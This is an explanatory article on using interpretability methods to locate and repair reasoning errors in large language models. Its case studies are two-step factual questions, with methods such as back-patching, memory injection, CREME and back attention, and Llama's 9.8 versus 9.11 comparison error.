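# Using interpretability tools to locate and repair faulty reasoning in large language models without retraining

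## Finding and repairing a reasoning error inside a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights automatically, so when a model gets a question wrong, its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They usually fix the error by training the model more, which takes new examples and computing time and can change weights throughout the model.

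Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. If researchers can use it to find where an answer goes wrong, they may be able to fix the error by changing only a few numbers there instead of retraining the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that put interpretability to practical use. The procedure in its title is to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, then change what that part does to improve the model. Logic and reasoning is one of the eight areas the survey covers, alongside safety, factual knowledge and more efficient training.

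### How a transformer answers a question

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. To process the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rare words take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching interpretability to non-experts, notes that one of Meta's Llama models needs four for "Colosseum". For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text are called activations. They change with the text, while the weights stay the same.

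Each layer updates the stream in two steps. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text, but not later ones, to the current position. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer then transforms the information at each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, so that an MLP layer can combine them into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. MLP layers also handle much of the model's fact retrieval.

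Both parts add their results to the stream and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The final state equals the starting list of numbers plus one contribution from every attention head and every MLP layer. This makes repair conceivable, because a researcher can delete, enlarge or replace one contribution and let the remaining layers run as usual.

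After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a table called the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model produces longer answers, including any written reasoning, by repeating these steps.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, traces some of the intermediate steps for the Dallas sentence. Internal signals for "Dallas" appear first, then signals for "Texas", and then a combination of "Texas" with "capital" that produces "Austin". The order matters because the layers run once per token in a fixed sequence. If "Texas" first appears in a late layer, earlier layers cannot use it at that position. Written reasoning loosens this limit because once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas",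 the word "Texas" is part of the input and every layer can use it from the start.

### Reasoning errors and missing knowledge

Suppose the model completes the sentence with "Houston". It may never have learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, in which case no rearrangement of its computation will produce the right word, and somebody has to supply the fact. But if the model correctly answers "Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?" separately, and fails only when a question needs both facts, it has made a reasoning error. A reasoning error occurs when the model has each fact or skill the answer requires but combines them wrongly.

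Asking the model each part separately is the easiest way to tell these apart, and it works well enough for two-step factual questions. Many tasks don't divide cleanly into parts, so researchers instead look for information that is present in the activations but missing from the answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that sorted medical cases into urgent and routine. A simple classifier reading the model's activations separated urgent from routine cases far better than the model's written answers did.

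The evidence does not quite show that the model "knew" the answer and failed to use it, though Basu and colleagues do describe a gap between knowledge and action. A classifier trained on labelled cases can pick up a pattern that no later layer is built to use, and in that case the model may lack a skill. A reasoning error is therefore easy to distinguish from missing knowledge in the Dallas example, but harder to distinguish in many real cases.

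### Tools for locating the fault

The logit lens shows which tokens a model would predict if a middle layer were its last. It multiplies that layer's residual stream by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens is applied at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When a model answers wrongly, the lens might show the right word ranked first at a middle layer and lower at a later one, which narrows the search for the error to the layers between those two.

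The logit lens can also mislead, because middle layers may store information in a form the final step was not meant to read. A word missing from the lens's list may still be encoded there differently. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens estimates the average effect of a middle-layer state on later outputs, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found it useful on tasks with several reasoning steps.

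A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. For example, one might collect activations from a few thousand arithmetic problems, label each by whether the model got it right, and train a probe to flag likely errors before the answer appears. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but high accuracy can be misleading because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise. The standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Passing this check is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

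A probe also requires the researcher to choose a property beforehand and label examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so an SAE learns to approximate each list of activations $h$ as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary $D$. This is written $h \approx Dz$, where $z$ contains the weights, nearly all of which are zero. The dictionary entries are called features, and people label each one by reading the passages where it is most active. An SAE might yield a feature that is active whenever Texas comes up, and a researcher could then check whether it is active on the Dallas question.

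The feature labels may be unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

An SAE describes a model's internal state but doesn't show how the model reached it. A transcoder is trained to stand in for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and approximates its output through a few active features, so a researcher can see, for example, "Texas" and "capital" going in and "Austin" coming out. Transcoders that span several layers are the basis of attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt. In one test on an 18-layer model, researchers replaced every MLP layer with its reconstruction, and the model's top prediction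 stayed the same on only about half the prompts. Barez and colleagues add that the match is worse for complex reasoning and arithmetic than for factual recall and grammar, which makes the method less useful for repairing reasoning.

Unlike the methods above, activation patching tests causes. It replaces an activation in one run with one taken from another run (or another layer) to see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two sentences. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They then run the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two runs, and if it still answers "Rome", the difference lies elsewhere.

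Researchers usually sweep over many layers, positions and sentence pairs, and score each patch by how much of the difference it recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{target}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{target}}}$$

$M$ can be any measure of the output, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The source is the Eiffel Tower run, and the target is the Colosseum run. A value near 1 means the patch reproduces nearly all of the difference between the two runs, and a value near 0 means it reproduces almost none of it. To study a reasoning error, researchers take the source from a problem the model solves and the target from a similar problem it gets wrong. Ablation is a simpler, related method that sets an activation to zero or to its average and measures what the model can no longer do.

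A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given "A B C A B", one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a later head uses this information to find the token that followed the first B and copy it, giving C. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating it, to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and by replacing everything outside it, to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. The remainder can matter a great deal to a repair, since other components may handle the unusual cases where the model fails.

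*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, where two things occur together, and it includes logit lens readings, probes and SAE labels. The middle rung is intervention, where changing one thing changes another. Patching and tested circuits reach this rung. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have led to a different answer on the same prompt.

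They argue that interpretability papers often describe evidence from one rung as if it came from a higher one. For example, a probe may predict errors very accurately even though adding its direction to the activations corrects none of them. Top-rung evidence also has a weakness when the goal is repair. If a researcher reruns one failed problem with a change and gets the right answer, the result shows that the change works for that problem, but not what it would do to the next one.

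Zhang and colleagues point out that the field also has no standard tests for deciding which locating method is best, and that many repairs rely on just one method. Some researchers doubt that finding the part of a model responsible for an error shows where to edit.

### Three kinds of repair

The lightest kind is inference-time repair, a change to activations during a run that leaves the stored weights as they were. Much of it is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream:

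$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

A common way to compute the direction $v$ is to take the average activation over cases where the model does the desired thing and subtract the average over cases where it does not. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Steering can also mean scaling a component, such as doubling the output of one attention head or reducing it to zero. Patching itself can serve as a repair if there is a good activation to patch in. Turning these changes off restores the original model. But someone has to apply them on every run and decide whether to apply them to all questions or only to those that look likely to go wrong.

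A weight edit is a small, targeted and lasting change to a model's stored weights. Researchers developed the technique mainly to edit facts. ROME, a 2022 method, uses a form of activation patching to find the MLP layers that matter for recalling a fact, then modifies weights there. An edited model needs no further intervention while it runs, but the change affects every text the model processes with those weights, including text unrelated to the original error.

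In targeted training, researchers choose some heads, MLP layers or individual weights, freeze all the others, and train the chosen ones on examples as usual, adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This fits the description "without retraining" only loosely, since it retrains a small part of the model. Zhang and colleagues group it with weight editing because both permanently alter a chosen subset of weights, which is sensible for their purposes.

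Steering along a direction or editing a weight usually requires a specific idea of what is wrong, and the result tests that idea. Training needs only a guess about where to look, because it finds its own solution within the weights it may change. It can succeed even when the researchers' account of the error is mistaken, so a successful repair by training is weaker evidence that they understood the fault.

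In the reasoning papers that Zhang and colleagues collect, targeted training is used mostly for arithmetic, where researchers locate the heads and MLP layers that perform the calculation and train only those. Steering is used mostly to change how a model approaches a problem. They also describe methods that use the model's internals to find a bad intermediate step, through a probe or a step-by-step check, and then try to correct it by having the model generate the step again.

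### Judging a repair

Any repair changes some answers that were wrong and some that were right. The correction rate is the share of originally wrong answers that it makes right. The disruption rate is the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. Together they give the net gain, in number of questions:

**net gain = wrong answers × correction rate − right answers × disruption rate**

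In their triage study, Basu and colleagues compare the number of missed emergencies that each change corrected with the number of correct detections it disrupted. Papers that report only the corrections leave out the disruptions, which can outnumber them.

A repair that corrects many errors can still lower accuracy if it disrupts too many right answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. One repair corrects 60 percent of the errors but disrupts 20 percent of the right answers, so it fixes 120 answers, spoils 160, and lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 percent. Another corrects 15 percent of the errors and disrupts 1 percent of the right answers, so it fixes 30, spoils 8, and raises accuracy to 82.2 percent.

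A repair raises a model's accuracy only if the disruption rate is lower than the correction rate multiplied by the model's original ratio of wrong answers to right ones. The more accurate the model already is, the lower this limit. With a correction rate of 60 percent, the disruption rate must stay below 60 percent for a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy, 15 percent for one at 80 percent, and about 3 percent for one at 95 percent. A repair with the same two rates can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

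A positive net gain still does not show that the researchers found the fault. Some wrong answers are close calls, and almost any disturbance will correct a few of them. On yes-or-no questions, every change to a wrong answer makes it right, so an intervention that turned the model's answers into coin flips would have a correction rate of 50 percent. It would also have a disruption rate of 50 percent, and the model described above would lose 300 right answers. Researchers therefore need to compare a repair with a random change of equal size, such as a random direction of the same length at the same layer, or the same number of randomly chosen heads. If the random change does about as well, locating the fault has contributed nothing. Barez and colleagues recommend controls of matched size when testing what a component does, and Basu and colleagues run random controls alongside their repairs.

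Generality is how well a repair made on one example works on others that need the same reasoning. A repair that helps the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas should also help when the question is reworded or asks about Miami instead. Testing this requires problems that weren't used to choose the layer, direction or strength of the intervention, because if researchers try enough settings, one will look good on the problems they used by luck.

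Locality is how well a repair leaves other abilities unchanged. Unlike the disruption rate, which covers right answers on the same task, locality covers everything else the model does, from translation to writing code, so nobody can test it completely. The closest Barez and colleagues come to a formula for it is their specificity score, which they propose for checking located components. The score divides the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the total size of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A repair that moved the target task by 12 points and three control tasks by 1 point each would score 12/15, or 0.8. The score ignores direction, though, so a change that ruined the target skill and affected little else could score just as high as one that improved it.

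## Two-step factual questions

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that models get about 40 percent of two-step questions wrong even when they answer both parts correctly when asked separately.

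These questions suit a first attempt at repair because researchers know which middle answer to look for. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 of them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. For each model, they removed questions it could answer from an incomplete prompt. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" may be guessing a famous name, and one that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" the same way may only have learned to associate the song with her.

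They then collected reasoning errors, in which the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately but got the full question wrong. For example, a model might name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his spouse, but fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The final sets contained 202 to 595 of these errors per model and a similar number of questions that the model answered correctly.

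### Finding John Lennon inside the model

The logit lens often misses names in early layers, so Biran and colleagues used *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a method for having a model put its own activations into words. A researcher runs the model on the question and saves the residual stream at the word "Imagine" after, say, layer 8. The model is then given an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researcher replaces the activation at "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue writing. If it writes "John Lennon" and a description of him, the name was recoverable from the saved activation, since the new prompt never mentions the song.

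This test is lenient because Biran and colleagues inserted each saved activation at every layer of the second run, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named John Lennon. In a 32-layer model, that makes 96 attempts per saved activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. They might derive John Lennon from a saved activation that represents only the song, in which case the method would indicate that he appeared earlier than he did.

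With those allowances, the results for correctly answered questions are fairly clear. Biran and colleagues could recover the middle answer at the word "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer at the last word, "is", in 71 to 86 percent. The middle answer became readable earlier than the final one, on average at layer 7.7 compared with layer 16.9 in the 40-layer Llama 2 13B. To test whether information passed between the two positions, they blocked attention from "is" back to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the output changed. Combining this test with two ways of reading the activations at "is", they found signs of a transfer in 71 to 97 percent of questions.

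*Hopping Too Late* is named for its explanation of the failures. If the model identifies John Lennon only in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that store the fact about his spouse.

The timing data support this only in part. In four of the six models, the middle answer appeared later on average when the model failed. The gap was three layers in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 against 8.9) but only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the middle answer came slightly earlier in failures. The timing of the transfer differs more consistently. In five of the six models, the first sign of information passing to the last word came earlier in failures than in successes, at about layer 20 instead of layer 29 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. Some failures may therefore happen because information passes from "Imagine" to the last word before it includes John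 Lennon.

### Back-patching

If the useful layers come too early, one remedy is to send the computation through them again. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. It is a form of activation patching in which the source and the target are the same question, at different layers:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the residual stream at one position, for example at "is" after layer 20.
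2. Run the same question again, and after layer 8 replace the residual stream at that position with the saved one.
3. Let layers 9 to 32 run as usual and see whether the model now writes "Yoko Ono".
4. Repeat with every other pair of layers in which the source is later than the target.

In this example, layers 9 to 20 run a second time, starting from a state that may already represent John Lennon. This doesn't require telling the model who John Lennon is or changing its weights. Patching at "is" also doesn't require knowing where the question divides into steps.

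The table gives the share of failures for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs.

| Model | Failures tested | Layer pairs | Solved by some pair at "Imagine" | Solved by some pair at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
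| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are the most that back-patching one position could achieve with a perfect way of choosing the pair of layers, not the correction rates a user would get. Biran and colleagues tried every pair and counted a question as solved if any pair worked, whereas someone using the model would have to choose one pair before seeing the answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe back-patching as a method of analysis rather than a practical repair.

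Trying hundreds of pairs also makes a lucky success much more likely. Suppose each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others. At least one of 496 pairs would then succeed on 39 percent of questions, which is close to several figures in the table. This calculation overstates the problem because real pairs are not independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations. But in 33 to 65 percent of the failures, Biran and colleagues could already read the correct final answer from the activations at "is", so an arbitrary disturbance might sometimes be enough to make the model output it.

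A control for this would patch in something irrelevant, such as an activation from an unrelated question, at all the same pairs of layers. Biran and colleagues report no such comparison. In Llama 2 13B, their patches at "is" worked mostly when they went from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts, and their patches at "Imagine" never worked when they went into the highest layers. Chance alone would not make patches from later layers more successful, though any patch into an early layer has more layers left in which to change the output.

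For questions the models already answered correctly, Biran and colleagues report success rates of 100 percent. Under the same any-pair rule, this means that at least one pair preserved the right answer for each question. The other 495 pairs could all have made the answer wrong, so the result does not show a disruption rate of zero.

### Choosing the layers in advance

Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of back-patching in *Auto-Patching*. They always copied activations from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which word positions to patch. For training data, they patched one position at a time in 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. The classifier learned to predict this from the activation alone.

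Accuracy rose from 18.45 to 23.63 percent, averaged over three runs. That is a net gain of about 53 questions in 1,024, or roughly 6 percent of the original errors. The ceiling for the same model in Biran and colleagues' experiment was 42 percent, but the two figures come from different questions, and Jan and colleagues don't mention removing questions whose separate facts the model lacked. They also don't report how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled, so the net gain could reflect 53 corrections and no disruptions, or 100 corrections and 47 disruptions.

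The classifier probably contributed little. When Jan and colleagues used it on whole questions, it selected almost every position for patching, leaving out only one or two, usually a start marker, an unknown symbol or a full stop. The method is therefore close to running layers 9 to 15 twice on the entire question. Patching so many positions also differs from the training data, where only one position changed at a time. Jan and colleagues write that the classifier did better than random choices of position, but they give no figures. They also describe no separate set of test questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

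Asking the same model to write out its reasoning gave 27.44 percent, which is higher than back-patching achieved and required no access to the model's internals. The advantage probably arises because writing out the first step puts John Lennon's name in the text. Biran and colleagues remark that written reasoning would be "far more effective" than back-patching if the only goal is to answer such questions well.

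An earlier experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They tried a related repair on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama. In the running example, the repair would have the model process "the performer of Imagine" by itself, then take the activation at the end of that phrase and insert it at the end of "The spouse of". On 46 questions whose parts the model could answer, the repair raised accuracy from 19.57 to 50 percent, while written reasoning reached only 35.71 percent. But the repair counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a researcher had to split each question by hand. Written reasoning got a single attempt and 20 tokens, barely enough for one step and the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and say that they were not trying to compete with written reasoning.

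### Supplying the middle answer

Other repairs avoid the search over layers by giving the model the missing name. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, worked with two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They suspected that the attention heads were failing to retrieve the middle answer, so they added it to the heads' output:

$$\tilde{a}_\ell = a_\ell + \tau\, B\, W_U^{\top}$$

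Here $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer ℓ, $B$ marks which vocabulary tokens make up "John Lennon", $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $\tau$ sets the injection strength. Memory injection uses $W_U$ in reverse to turn words into something like an activation. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best combination for each model and dataset.

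On 106 handwritten questions, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 45 percent in the smaller model and 68 percent in the larger. On 1,000 questions generated from a database, it rose by 424 percent in the smaller model and 204 percent in the larger. These are relative increases, so even a large one may leave the model's answer wrong. For example, injecting "Thor" raised the probability that the smaller model would complete "The God of Thunder is the son of" with "Odin" fourfold, but only from 0.84 to 3.37 percent.

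Another problem with the 424 percent figure is that the smaller model seems to have mostly lacked the facts needed to answer those 1,000 questions. It initially gave the right answers an average probability of 0.086 percent. When the question named the middle answer, leaving only one step, the average was 0.07 percent, so removing the reasoning step did not help. The handwritten questions are a fairer test of reasoning because their one-step versions were clearly easier than the two-step versions (16 percent against 9 percent). The injection helped much less on those questions.

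As a random control, Sakarvadia and colleagues injected common words in place of the middle answer. These usually lowered the right answer's probability, and the largest average increase from any group of words was 17.6 percent, so the content of the injection matters. But the control doesn't show that the model took the second step. Adding "John Lennon" to the activations could make "Yoko Ono" more likely just because the two names often appear together. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, later extended the tests to larger models, up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and still reported 424 percent as the largest gain.

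Li and colleagues turned the same idea into a weight edit called CREME. They first sorted the mistakes Llama 2 7B made on 200 two-step examples. The most common type, at 36 percent, was stopping halfway, which here would mean answering "John Lennon". In another 12 percent, the model took a shortcut. For example, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it answered Italy instead of England.

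To find where to edit, Li and colleagues ran the model on the full question and on its second half, "The spouse of John Lennon is", which it answers correctly. They copied the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time from the second run into the first. Copying attention outputs at the last word, around layers 18 and 19, raised the right answer's probability the most. CREME then changes the matrix $W$ through which those attention heads write to the residual stream. Let $k_*$ be the input to that matrix during the full question, and $v_*$ its output during "The spouse of John Lennon is". The edit finds a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

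$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold inputs and outputs for ordinary text from Wikipedia. The constraint makes the full question produce the output that worked for the easier one, and the minimisation keeps everything else as close as possible to how it was. The calculation is borrowed from ROME, the fact-editing method, but CREME never uses the final answer, Yoko Ono.

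Li and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer with that of the wrong answer the model had originally given. In Llama 2 7B, the right answer was more probable in 59.5 percent of cases before the edit and 87.5 percent after it. On reworded versions of the same questions, the share rose from 35.7 to 52.9 percent. Memory injection reached only 63.0 percent on the original questions and 40.3 percent on the reworded ones. The starting figures are odd, since the set consisted entirely of questions the model had failed. They show that this measure is not a correction rate, because the model may not write the right answer even when it is more probable than one particular wrong answer.

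The edit also improved answers to different questions with the same first step. In one example, Llama 2 had said that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, was French. After an edit based on that one question, the model correctly gave the nationality of Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe. When asked in which city Dupin's creator died, it now answered Baltimore instead of Paris. Across the dataset, the right answers to related questions became 127 percent more likely on average. This shows only narrow generalization. The model got better at using the fact that Poe created Dupin, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it got better at two-step questions about other people.

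One test of locality was whether the corrected answer also became more likely on unrelated two-step questions. Its probability on those questions started at about 0.3 percent and rose by 86 percent with CREME and by 2,672 percent with memory injection. An injection meant to produce "Yoko Ono" would thus have made the model more likely to give that answer to questions unrelated to her. CREME had a much smaller effect on unrelated questions, although the test covered only factual ones.

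Both methods require someone to know that the middle answer is John Lennon. That person could simply ask "The spouse of John Lennon is" instead, and the model is already known to answer such direct questions correctly for the failures in Li and colleagues' dataset, so memory injection has little practical use. CREME is somewhat more useful because one edit can help with later questions about the same subject, but someone still has to spot the failure and write the easier question.

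### Training a path back to earlier layers

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) keeps the idea of sending information backwards but uses training to determine what to send. It also studies a different wording, equivalent to "Imagine's performer's spouse is". The order matters because a model cannot use later words when processing earlier ones. At the word "performer's", the model has processed the same text as in "Imagine's performer is", so its upper layers begin to produce the answer "John Lennon". If the last word later copies information from those layers, that information strongly favours John Lennon and only weakly favours Yoko Ono.

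If this is right, models should often give the middle answer, and they do. On 568 questions where every answer was a person, Llama 2 7B was right 52.3 percent of the time and gave the middle answer 42.4 percent of the time. Activation patching showed that the upper layers at the equivalent of "performer's" had a stronger influence when the model was wrong than when it was right. Yu and colleagues describe this as partly in line with Biran and colleagues' account. They also find that the information arrives late, but in their results some of the layers that could use it do respond, and the middle answer outweighs what those layers produce.

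Yu and colleagues' remedy is a new attention component. After the model has processed the question once, the component lets each position in layer 6 copy information from its own or any earlier position, in layer 6 or above. It adds this information to the input of layer 6, and the model runs again from there. They froze the original weights and trained only the new ones, which number about 160,000, or 0.002 percent of the size of Llama 3 8B.

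On two-step questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8 to 42.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5 to 37.0 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 8.8 to 40.1 percent in Mistral 7B. These gains are much larger than the one from fixed back-patching. Unlike Biran and colleagues' percentages, they don't depend on choosing layers after seeing each answer.

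However, they depend on training, and Yu and colleagues did not give the original models an equal amount of training in another way, such as by training a similar number of ordinary weights in layer 6. The component may have learned to send the representation of John Lennon back to an earlier layer, as intended, or part of the gain may have come from practice with the format and the kinds of facts in the dataset. One example supports the first explanation. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained component copied mainly from layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", where the model would have represented her name.

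Two side experiments on addition are better controlled. In the first, Yu and colleagues trained three small transformers from scratch on the same problems. A one-layer model reached 83.8 percent accuracy and a two-layer model 92.5 percent. A one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8 percent with just over half the two-layer model's weights. In the second, they gave the original 7B Llama the same training with back attention at different layers. Accuracy peaked at 93.2 percent at layer 6, up from 67.1 percent without back attention, and fell steadily as they moved it higher. Since every version got the same training, back attention does seem to help, and it helps more when it leads to an early layer. Both experiments tested arithmetic, so the size of the effect on factual questions remains unclear.

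### Does the middle answer come first?

All of these repairs assume that the model finds John Lennon and then uses him to find Yoko Ono. There is good evidence that models use the middle answer. Li and colleagues took the activations at the last word and erased as much of the middle answer as the logit lens could detect. Doing this at layers 15 to 20 made the right final answer less likely, while erasing randomly chosen words had almost no effect.

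Anthropic's researchers got a more striking result with the Dallas sentence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They turned down Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas and turned on features for California, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". When they used features for Georgia, from a sentence about Savannah, it answered "Atlanta". The later part of the computation evidently looked up the capital of whichever state it was given.

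The swaps made a right answer wrong, so they were not repairs, but they suggest how a repair might work. If a model's activations represented George Harrison where they should represent John Lennon, replacing Harrison's representation with Lennon's should lead the model to name the right spouse. Someone would again have to know that Lennon was correct. The same study found a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that did not pass through Texas, so even here the model was doing more than taking two steps in order.

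Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that the ordered account does not hold in general. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. In four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word, while the first middle answer became readable at layer 5.6, at the word naming the subject. This order would be impossible if each step needed the result of the one before it.

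For two-step questions, the averages still fit the older account. In Llama 3, the middle answer appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. But individual questions vary a lot. Among the 258 two-step questions where both answers were readable, the final answer appeared first in 37 percent. The share was 46 percent for three-step questions and 70 percent for four-step questions.

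Some of these early appearances may be artifacts of the method. Many answers in Liu and colleagues' dataset are countries, cities or languages, and a model continuing a list that begins with Syria might name the right country by chance. They tried to filter out such guesses by discarding the continuations least similar to the question. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first middle answer without filtering. The strictest version of one filter cut this lead to 0.2 layers, while another left it at 0.8. In GPT-J, the final answer did not appear before the first middle answer on average, even without filtering. Shortcuts could also make the final answer appear early. Liu and colleagues required only that the model answer the full question and each of its parts. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they do not describe removing questions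 with shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the final answer, and later attention layers select the one that fits. The model gets a two-step question wrong when the early layers recall the final answer too weakly or the later ones don't select it. On this view, back-patching works because putting information from deep layers into shallow ones strengthens the early recall of "Yoko Ono", not because the model gets a second chance to look up John Lennon's spouse. This is a reinterpretation of existing results, and Liu and colleagues ran no back-patching experiments of their own.

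Both explanations predict that back-patching will sometimes work, so its success can't show which is right. To distinguish them, an experiment could erase the representation of John Lennon from the saved activation before patching it in. The repair should mostly stop working if the model uses that representation to look up his spouse, but it should still work if the patch strengthens "Yoko Ono" directly.

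## Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that Meta released in 2024, often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. This looks like a reasoning error rather than missing knowledge, because the same model answers correctly when the prompt is formatted slightly differently. But the comparison has no intermediate answer like John Lennon, so researchers don't know in advance what to look for in the activations. Two teams have traced the error to different parts of the model.

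A common explanation, which neither team adopted, is based on how the numbers are split into tokens. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 9.11 often reaches a model as "9", "." and "11". A model that compares only the last tokens would find 11 larger than the 8 in 9.8. This can't fully explain Llama's errors, since the numbers contain the same tokens in the formats where it answers correctly and the formats where it fails.

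### Neurons for September 11 and Bible verses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released a tool called Monitor in October 2024. It shows which neurons (individual activations inside the MLP layers) respond most strongly as Llama answers a question, groups them by topic, and lets the user turn a group up or down. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at a machine learning conference that December, Steinhardt listed the 9.8 error among the puzzles the lab had studied with Monitor.

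The topics come from labels that another model wrote. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

The neurons most suspected of causing the 9.8 error had labels about the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so a model that partly treats the numbers as verses or dates might favour 9.11. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Transluce reduced the error rate by 21 percent by turning these neurons down, which could mean either that about a fifth of the errors disappeared or that the rate fell by 21 percentage points.

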